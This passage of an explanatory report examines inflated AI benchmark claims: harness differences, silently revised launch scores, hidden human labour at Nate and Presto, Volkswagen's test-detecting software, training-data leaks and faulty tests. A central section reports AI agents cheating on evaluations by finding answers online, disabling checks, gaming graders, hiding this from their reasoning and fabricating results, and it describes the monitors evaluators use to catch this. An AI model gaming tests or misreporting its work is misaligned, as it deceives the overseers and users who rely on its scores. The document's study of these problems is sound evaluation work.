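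The standard harness works the same way for every company's model and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. Buntz (2026) explains in the magazine R&D World that the other harness is specific to OpenAI and preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next.

OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that retains a model's reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long session so the model can continue. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with this harness.

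This argument is reasonable, because the harness works through the Responses API, the interface OpenAI sells to software developers, and a customer can use the same settings. For that customer, the 62.7% is the result for a weaker system than the one they would build. The stronger harness also cost less to run, at about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000.

The 99.9% is a poor basis for comparing models, though, unless the others get similar help. OpenAI's page listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, a score from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the two scores come from different tests. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra* quoted a note from OpenAI estimating that Sol would score about 30% with the stronger harness. If that estimate is right, Astra leads by about 70 points when both models use the stronger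 harness. It leads by 55 when both use the standard one, and by 92 in the scores OpenAI published. Astra did much better than Sol in all three comparisons, so OpenAI had little need to use the unequal one.

ARC Prize has said it will publish both results side by side from now on. Its own figures also differed slightly, with co-founder François Chollet giving the standard score as 66% in a post and the foundation's table listing it as 62.7%.

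### Scores that changed within hours

OpenAI published the Astra launch page shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, took it down, and reposted it later that afternoon with different scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that some scores had changed again by the following evening.

| Test | Model | Scores in the order published | Effect on Astra's standing |
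|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2%, 2%, 4.2% | Better, then reversed |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2%, 9.4%, 12.2% | Worse, then reversed |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Astra | 97.6% throughout | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 87.8%, 78%, 83% | Better, then partly reversed |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83%, 80.5%, 83% | Better, then reversed |
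| Coding | Astra | 57.7%, 57.9% | Slightly better |
| ExploitBench, internal version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5%, 11.5% | Worse |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6%, 58.1% | Worse |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 54.5%, 56.4% | Worse |

An earlier draft that OpenAI sent to journalists had also put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%, while the live page gave 99.99%.

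OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because settings usually keep changing in the last days before a launch. The changes also give OpenAI's account some support, since several made Astra look worse beside other models and the company reversed the most flattering one within about a day.

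Noise may explain the mathematics scores. Every score in those rows corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 41, which suggests that the test had 41 problems. Claude Fable 5.1's drop of nearly ten points would then be a difference of four problems, which a new run or a different setting could plausibly produce. The drop is still more than "a few percentage points", and readers who saw only percentages could not tell how few problems the test had.

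The changes to the hallucination rate (how often a model makes things up) are harder to excuse. In the first version of the page, Astra's rate was about a third of its predecessor's, and in the second it was about a fifth. OpenAI went back to the first pair of figures, so it presumably thinks they are right. If so, the page misreported Astra's rate during the first hours in which most people could open it. If both pairs were right for different settings, the page misled readers by not naming the settings. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on Astra had "barely any details" about this test and did not give the number of questions, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

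Under either explanation, OpenAI briefly misreported the figure as 2%, though nothing in the record shows that anyone intended to. OpenAI was right to restore the 4.2%, but it replaced the figures without saying so, so someone who had copied down the 2% would not learn that it had changed. Chen would like companies to state what is different about a test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI also kept changing its reason for withdrawing the page. It first told Forlini that the cause was a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally something it could not disclose but said was unrelated to the scores. These changes gave readers less reason to trust its explanation of the scores.

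### Hidden human labour

A company can also get a high score for automation by having people do the work. Customers may be satisfied, since the order arrives either way. But the difference matters a great deal to an investor, because software can serve a million more customers at little extra cost, while a service that depends on human workers has to keep hiring.

Nate, a New York company founded in 2018, offered an app that was supposed to complete purchases on any shopping website with one tap. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued its founder, Albert Saniger, in April 2025. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI made the purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were entering them by hand. In February 2020 an investor asked him how often a human had to intervene. According to the complaint, he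 replied that "success ranges from 93% to 97%" and that it was above 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate. In June 2021 an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

The investor who asked that question had also tried the app, and the purchase appeared to work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly. If that is true, investors could not have discovered the problem by trying the product, because they received special treatment. The company's internal dashboard, which displayed the automation rate, was better evidence. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a summary of a parallel criminal indictment by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District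 of New York, Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and told employees that the data were a "trade secret".

Nate began using automated "bots" for a significant share of orders in the autumn of 2021, after it closed its main fundraising round. The SEC calls the bots much less advanced than the AI Nate's founder had described, since each could handle only the websites it was built for. In June 2022 the news site The Information published an article that cast doubt on the company's claims. Nate could not complete its next fundraising round and shut down in January 2023.

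These remain allegations. Saniger pleaded not guilty. In June 2026, *The First Real Test* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described both cases as still in their early stages. The criminal court had set a conference for November 5, 2026. The briefing calls this the first case over claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement.

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) finds that the company told investors about "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. These rates measured the share of orders that restaurant staff did not have to touch, but workers in the Philippines, India and other places were handling orders out of sight.

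In the first version built on Presto's own technology, speech recognition turned the customer's words into text, a worker abroad read the text and entered the order, and the system converted the confirmation back into speech. This version could not process any order without the worker. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders. Many of the earlier figures came from a different system, because until September 2022 every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto had not verified the rates Hi Auto supplied.

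The SEC describes a professional analyst who covered Presto's shares and took the company's "non-intervention" rates to refer to any human involvement. Even if the term was accurate as Presto used it, an ordinary investor could reasonably have read it as the analyst did. Within Presto, one executive warned colleagues in October 2022 that "automation rate" implied there was no supervision. Another objected in January 2023 that the company was advertising 95% accuracy when the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

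The rates measured something real under a misleading name, but Presto also made claims that were untrue on any reading. The SEC found that Presto said in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that its product eliminated human order taking. In August 2023, the company falsely claimed that Presto Voice "consistently takes over 95% of the orders without any human intervention", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?*.

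Presto corrected its claims in stages after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that it used off-site workers. In November it said that more than 70% of orders needed them, but this was also misleading because the figure covered only the few restaurants with the advanced version. In December it said that workers handled every order at most of the other sites that used its technology. It also disclosed that the non-intervention rate, even by Presto's narrow definition, averaged 85% across restaurants with that technology.

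Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to an order not to break the same rules again, and the SEC imposed no civil penalty. The SEC considered the company's financial condition, its cooperation and its changes to its disclosures when accepting the settlement. A week before the order, Presto Automation (2025) announced that a group of investors was buying its assets and would continue the business privately as Presto Phoenix, with the same technology and team and $18 million in new capital.

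### Software that recognises the test

Nate's alleged VIP list depended on people to spot the testers, while Volkswagen automated the detection. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States that met the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, in the laboratory but greatly exceeded it on the road.

US regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver followed a schedule of speeds that manufacturers knew in advance. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation from September 2015, software in the engine's computer detected these tests by monitoring the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, the speed follows the official schedule and the driver doesn't need to steer. When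 the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a "road" setting that made them less effective, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

Volkswagen's engineers did this because they had concluded that they could not build a diesel engine that met the stricter US limits and also attracted enough customers, according to the statement of facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. The statement also says that some cars developed hardware faults, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping them in test mode during ordinary driving, which put more strain on the exhaust system. The engineers changed the software to distinguish tests from ordinary driving more reliably and installed the update in cars already on the road, while telling regulators and customers that it would help with durability and emissions.

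Regulators could not find the software by repeating the laboratory test, because every repetition triggered the clean mode. Road tests exposed it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars in normal driving. The researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on Californian city streets, highways and hills. Their report, published in May 2014, found that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another manufacturer, generally stayed at or below the limit.

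The result was hard to dismiss. Both Volkswagens passed when the researchers tested them on rollers, so they were not simply broken, and the third car, also a diesel, came close to its laboratory performance on the same kinds of road. The measurements did not prove intent, because hills, traffic and hard acceleration can also raise emissions. Volkswagen offered explanations of that sort and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested recalled cars and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its cars contained software designed to detect the test, after regulators made clear that they would not approve the 2016 models without an adequate explanation. It later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

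In this case the mismatch is strong evidence of intent. A company might forget to mention a computing budget or choose an unclear name for a statistic, but it is very hard to see how engineers could accidentally write software that detects an emissions test and weakens the controls when no test is running.

### When a footnote is enough

A best-case score can be the right one to publish. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help a hacker needs its highest score, since a determined hacker will not stop at the default settings. Researchers may also want to know what a technology can do regardless of cost. But a buyer usually wants to know how the product on sale will perform at a price they can afford.

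If customers can buy the configuration that the developer tested, a footnote that names it and gives its cost is usually enough, because readers then know how to get that performance. Such a footnote could be enough for Astra's 99.9%, provided that the scores beside it came from an equivalent harness or the page made the difference obvious.

When customers cannot buy the tested configuration, the note should include the score they can expect. A specialist can infer something from "aggressive test-time compute," but everyone would have understood "about 10% at lower settings." A difference of a fraction of a point can go in a footnote, but a drop from 25% to 10% belongs beside the headline score. Testing every setting may be expensive, as the cost of the ARC-AGI-3 runs suggests, but developers need only one run at the setting most customers will use to give buyers this information.

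General disclaimers are less useful. OpenAI's page for Astra says "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much reasoning the model does before it answers. This is better than nothing, but readers still can't tell which effort level produced a given score or how far the score drops at the level they would pay for. Taking the highest of several noisy results also adds some luck, as with the variants on the Arena. And if different scores come from different levels, a customer who picks one level may not get all of them. A stricter rule would suit every score on the page. OpenAI applied it to its older model when it considered restoring GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on ExploitBench because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

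A footnote also cannot make a false headline true. Presto could have explained in small print that "automated" orders included orders typed in by a worker in Manila, but those orders would still not have been automated. An honest footnote to Volkswagen's test results would have said that the cars met the limit only during testing, and no regulator who read it would have approved the cars.

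## Scores inflated by leaked answers, faulty tests and cheating models

A developer can test exactly the model it sells and publish every result, yet still mislead readers if the model can pass the test without the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) states that a score supports a claim about an ability only if success in the test requires that ability. Success doesn't require it if the model saw the answers in training, can find them during the test, or can pass the grading software with wrong work. Grading software can also reject correct work, which may make a model look worse than it is.

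### Answers in the training data

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the public internet, which contains the questions and answers of many benchmarks. *Contamination* occurs when test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes unusually direct evidence of leaked answers. Researchers gave four base models, which have had their main training but no later tuning, some solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, although none of these were in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, along with the reference solutions, and in one case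 copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

The researchers then marked every reproduced question wrong and recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

The lower figure is a minimum, because it assumes that ERNIE could not have answered any of the leaked questions without the leak. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of the questions. It scored 91.2% before the adjustment and 17.2% after it, so it must have answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and about 86% of the others. If the others were equally hard and had not leaked, the leak added about 5 points to its score, not the 74 that the adjustment removed. The true effect could be larger, because the researchers counted only word-for-word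 matches and some of the other questions may have leaked too.

Finding a leak does not show how much it raised a model's score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect using 2,048 invented programming tasks, each with four options and nothing to indicate which was right. Two copies of each of two models were trained separately, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Training on the answers raised accuracy by between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points over the 25% expected from guessing, and most of the gain remained when the tasks were reworded. The tasks were artificial and the effect varied threefold, so these figures cannot be used to correct another model's score. Exposure does not guarantee recall, since even the most affected model answered only 36% of the questions correctly after training on the answers.

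Investigators can also change the questions and see whether the score falls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test of two Chinese models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may have been harder, though, and the comparison included no model known to be free of contamination.

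Kimi K3.1 Pro also stated rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests. For a task on harmonising a melody in the style of Bach, it listed the vocal ranges that the tests would check, although its instructions did not mention them. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so that example alone is weak evidence. The comparison with the older Kimi K3 is stronger evidence, because an automated judge found possible hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks and in K3's work on only one.

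### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard measure of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a real problem report from an open-source software project and asks for a fix. The fix counts only if it passes hidden tests. The project's own programmers wrote most of these tests, each to check one particular fix.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

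| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests require a function with a particular name that the task never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The original fix solved three problems and the tests check all three, but the task describes one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which it chose because a model often failed them. Faulty tests cause failures, so the rate among the other 362 tasks is probably lower. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. The faulty tests had been lowering scores and left little room for better models to score higher.

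OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2, one of its models, had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task didn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. It did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score.

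Leaked answers and faulty tests make each other worse. If the tests require a function name that the task never mentions, a model that solves the problem independently will usually fail, while one that remembers the original fix will pass. The 31 nearly impossible tasks were worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the previous six months. Some of the passes on those tasks may have been good guesses, but a reader could not tell how much of the recent progress came from better programming and how much from recall.

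OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that let incomplete fixes through could explain many of those passes. Such tests were the reviewing engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, although OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

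Programming benchmarks built from public code do not always show signs of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared two leading models' successful solutions with the reference solutions and found that they shared only about a third to a half of the added lines. Word-for-word copying would produce more overlap, but the result does not rule out contamination.

### Answers within reach during the test

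Many newer benchmarks test *agents*, models that can run programs, edit files and sometimes search the internet. An agent that has never seen a test question may still be able to look up the answer during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. The definition covers *solution contamination*, in which the agent obtains information that gives the answer away, and *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the scoring software without doing the task.

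CAISI searched its old test records for two kinds of cheating. For example, agents had found published solutions online, or disabled a check in a program when the task was to fix the underlying fault. Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of the records on one cybersecurity benchmark and 4.8% on another. On SWE-bench Verified, the two kinds together accounted for about 0.3%. CAISI reported that unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

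Those records came from models released up to 2025. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found far higher rates among some newer models. It examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks and counted a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly used an improper method that affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with at least one violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

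These percentages are not comparable with CAISI's, which are shares of all attempts, including failed ones. Luo and colleagues caution that the agents did not all have the same access to the internet or to each project's history, where many of the answers were. The rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, another programming test, it was 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model that cheats less than its predecessor can look like a worse programmer to readers who see only the two scores. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in this comparison than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13.

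### The AI Security Institute's study

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for attempts to cheat in its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut towards the goal that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. AISI's use of the word does not imply that a model meant to deceive.

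In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, so some hacking is allowed within limits set by the rules. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat. A separate language model read the full record of each attempt and flagged cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified to see how many it missed. Because it still misses some, AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

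According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tried to cheat: GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of attempts, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.4's rate is based on 67 of 475 attempts, so its standard error is 1.6 points if the attempts were independent. If the other models had similar numbers of attempts, chance could explain the differences among the OpenAI models but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of the model's training matter more.

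Asking the models did not reliably reveal cheating, because they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, and AISI thinks they may have genuinely misunderstood. Their written reasoning was not much more useful. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that in 40% of cases GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised.

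The rates count attempts, so they do not mean that AISI's published scores were 8 to 14% too high. AISI reviews the records behind those scores by hand and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has contributed to them. A developer who ran the same tests without such a review would have no basis for making the same claim.

### One set of runs, three answers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, could not settle on a *50% time horizon* for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this measure as the task length, in the time a human expert would need, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths and estimates how its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

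A model's measured time horizon depends on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheats. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two properly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if METR counts cheating as failure, 40% if it discards those attempts and 70% if it accepts them. Only the last rate puts the time horizon above the length of these tasks.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review the report, and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. It published all three results:

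| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR (2026) had already warned in January that it had relatively few tasks hard enough for the newest models.

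METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how often the model will do what they ask, but it understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks properly. Discarding the attempts inflates the score if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, because that removes likely failures. Counting the attempts as successes gives the model credit for programming it did not do.

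The choice also affects how the model compares with others. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both. METR concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the best existing ones, but based that judgement on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared.

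METR's finding does not conflict with AISI's, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had an unremarkable rate of cheating. METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures cheating, likewise found that the measured rate depends on the task's framing, the tools the agent may use, the grader and the harness.

### What evaluators do about it

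Reading the records of each attempt is the basic safeguard, but there are often too many for people to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three language models compare each record with a list of known kinds of cheating and rate their confidence that it shows cheating from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case as cheating if the average rating was at least 5, and people then confirmed each successful case. Human review removes false alarms, but CAISI acknowledges that the process can still miss cheating. AISI expects both its monitor and its manual review to become less effective as models improve, and says that pressure to publish quickly could leave evaluators too little time to check.

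Evaluators can also prevent some cheating. CAISI recommends closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the task, and agreeing on what agents may use in each benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling agents not to use the visible answers mostly stopped them. But the models in AISI's tests also had rules, and some considered whether an action would break them and then took it anyway.

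Faulty tasks can be hard to repair. After Luo and colleagues blocked the route one agent had used to reach protected information, other agents could still reach it another way. The researchers therefore had agents attempt each repaired task again and checked the new passes as strictly as the old ones. No agent reached the protected information after the final repairs, but the researchers tested this on only three cases.

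A model may also behave differently because it is reasoning about how it will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that tests in which this happens can be treated much like contaminated ones. On a set of tests, OpenAI found more of this reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol than in its predecessor, but it found very little in simulations of ordinary use. This check can only detect reasoning that the model writes down.

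### When the developer becomes responsible

A score inflated by leaked answers or cheating can be a misreport from the day it is published, because the definition of misreporting doesn't depend on intent. Whether the developer is to blame depends on what it knew and what it could easily have found out.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 photographs in Larkspur's test were also in its training data, because one hospital had supplied both collections. The program classifies all 200 correctly, along with 700 of the other 800. Its maker publishes 90%, but the program's accuracy on new photographs is 87.5%. If the maker compared the collections and missed some copies that the hospital had cropped, it made an honest error. If it never compared them, it was careless, because nobody else had both collections and the check would have taken little effort. If a customer then reports that a test photograph looks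 familiar, the maker has a specific reason to check. If it keeps publishing the 90% without checking, it is responsible for the misreport even if it still doesn't know the true figure.

Developers of language models often seem to report test scores without checking whether the answers leaked into the training data. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and every developer knows that public tests can get into training data. Only Baidu can search ERNIE's training data, so outsiders had to infer the leak from what the model wrote. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does not show that Baidu knew of the leak or intended it. But if Baidu now advertised ERNIE's perfect score on HumanEval without mentioning the leak, it could no longer call the omission an honest mistake.

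Cheating during a test is similar, because the developer has the records of its own tests. In the GPT-5.6 system card, as quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Readers can't tell from such a general warning which scores to doubt or by how much.

A developer has good reason to publish its corrected score beside the uncorrected one. If its rivals' scores are inflated too, correcting only its own would make its model look worse than it is. The uncorrected score alone doesn't allow a fair comparison either, because contamination differs between models, as the comparison of ERNIE and DeepSeek shows.

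Corrected scores can also mislead. SWE Atlas notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened three programming benchmarks for signs of memorisation and left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. Excluding them is more careful than ignoring memorisation, but it leaves room for selective reporting unless the developer sets the exclusion rule before the test and publishes the scores with and without the excluded problems. A developer that cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth can say so and publish them all, as METR did.

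## Accuracy claims that fail outside the developer's own data

In medical research, *internal validation* means testing a program on cases set aside from the developer's own data, and *external validation* means testing it on people or data the developer did not supply. Programs often do worse in external validation, even when no answers have leaked and the grading is sound. The cases a developer sets aside usually come from the same clinics, cameras and record-keepers as its training cases, so a good score on them may not carry over to other places.

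One reason these claims fail is that the patients differ. Larkspur's maker might collect its photographs at a specialist hospital, where many melanomas are large and advanced. A family doctor sees smaller, earlier ones, which are harder to tell from harmless moles. Sensitivity and specificity would probably both be lower at the family doctor's clinic, although the earlier clinic example assumed they would stay the same. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of medical AI, adds that hospitals differ in their practices and data quality.

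The developer and the customer may also define the outcome differently. If Larkspur's maker counted a mole as a melanoma whenever a hospital had billed for treating one, the program would learn to predict which moles are billed as melanomas, but a doctor wants to know what a biopsy would find.

The developer's data may also contain information that will not exist yet when a customer needs the prediction. In old records, for example, patients whom a doctor referred to a surgeon are much more likely to have melanoma. A program that uses the referral will score well on those records because the referral reflects the doctor's own judgement, but it can't help a doctor who is still deciding whether to refer.

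### When one person in a hundred has the condition

As at Larkspur's clinic, fewer alarms will be right where a condition is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity hold up. The share of people who have the condition is called the *prevalence* or *base rate*, and

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the condition. It flags 90 of the 100 people who have it and 990 of the 9,900 who don't. Only 90 of the 1,080 people it flags, or about 8%, have the condition.

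Even if the system caught every real case, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 9%. For 90% of alarms to be correct at this prevalence, the developer would have to raise specificity to 99.9%.

A program whose alarms are right 8% of the time can still be useful. If 1% of people have the condition, a person the program flags is eight times as likely to have it as a person picked at random. That may justify a cheap second test, but it would not justify surgery.

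Developers of medical software often report a different measure, the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). This is the probability that the program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence or on the score at which the program raises an alarm, so it is convenient for comparing programs. But a hospital can't use it to work out how many alarms will be right.

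### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, released a model that rates each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published a much lower figure in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They reviewed the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these, or 7%. Using the model's scores from before sepsis began, the researchers found an AUROC of 0.63.

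If the hospital had raised an alarm at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It would have caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%, and about 12% of its alarms would have been right. This is only slightly better than flagging the same number of patients at random, which would have caught 18% of the cases and been right 7% of the time. Only 183 of the cases the model caught were patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, and these were the patients an alarm could have helped most.

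Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported at the time that Epic disputed the study. Epic said the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model, and had used a low threshold suited to a team that wanted to flag more patients. The threshold objection is weak. The model already missed two-thirds of cases, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but made it miss even more. It also would not have changed the AUROC. The tuning objection is more plausible because patients and records differ between hospitals.

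In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he called "imprecise" and not clinically meaningful. Both AUROCs could therefore be correct, each for its own definition of sepsis.

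### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already ordered treatment.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested a sepsis prediction model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. When they counted every score up to the moment a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUROC was 0.62. When they excluded scores from after the first sign that staff had recognised the problem, such as a blood culture or an antibiotic order, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. At that hospital, the model apparently could not usefully identify sepsis before the staff did.

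*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of the first version of Epic's model. At least one outside test therefore matched the best figure Epic reported, but a hospital that saw only Epic's figures could not have known how much worse its own might be.

### The second version

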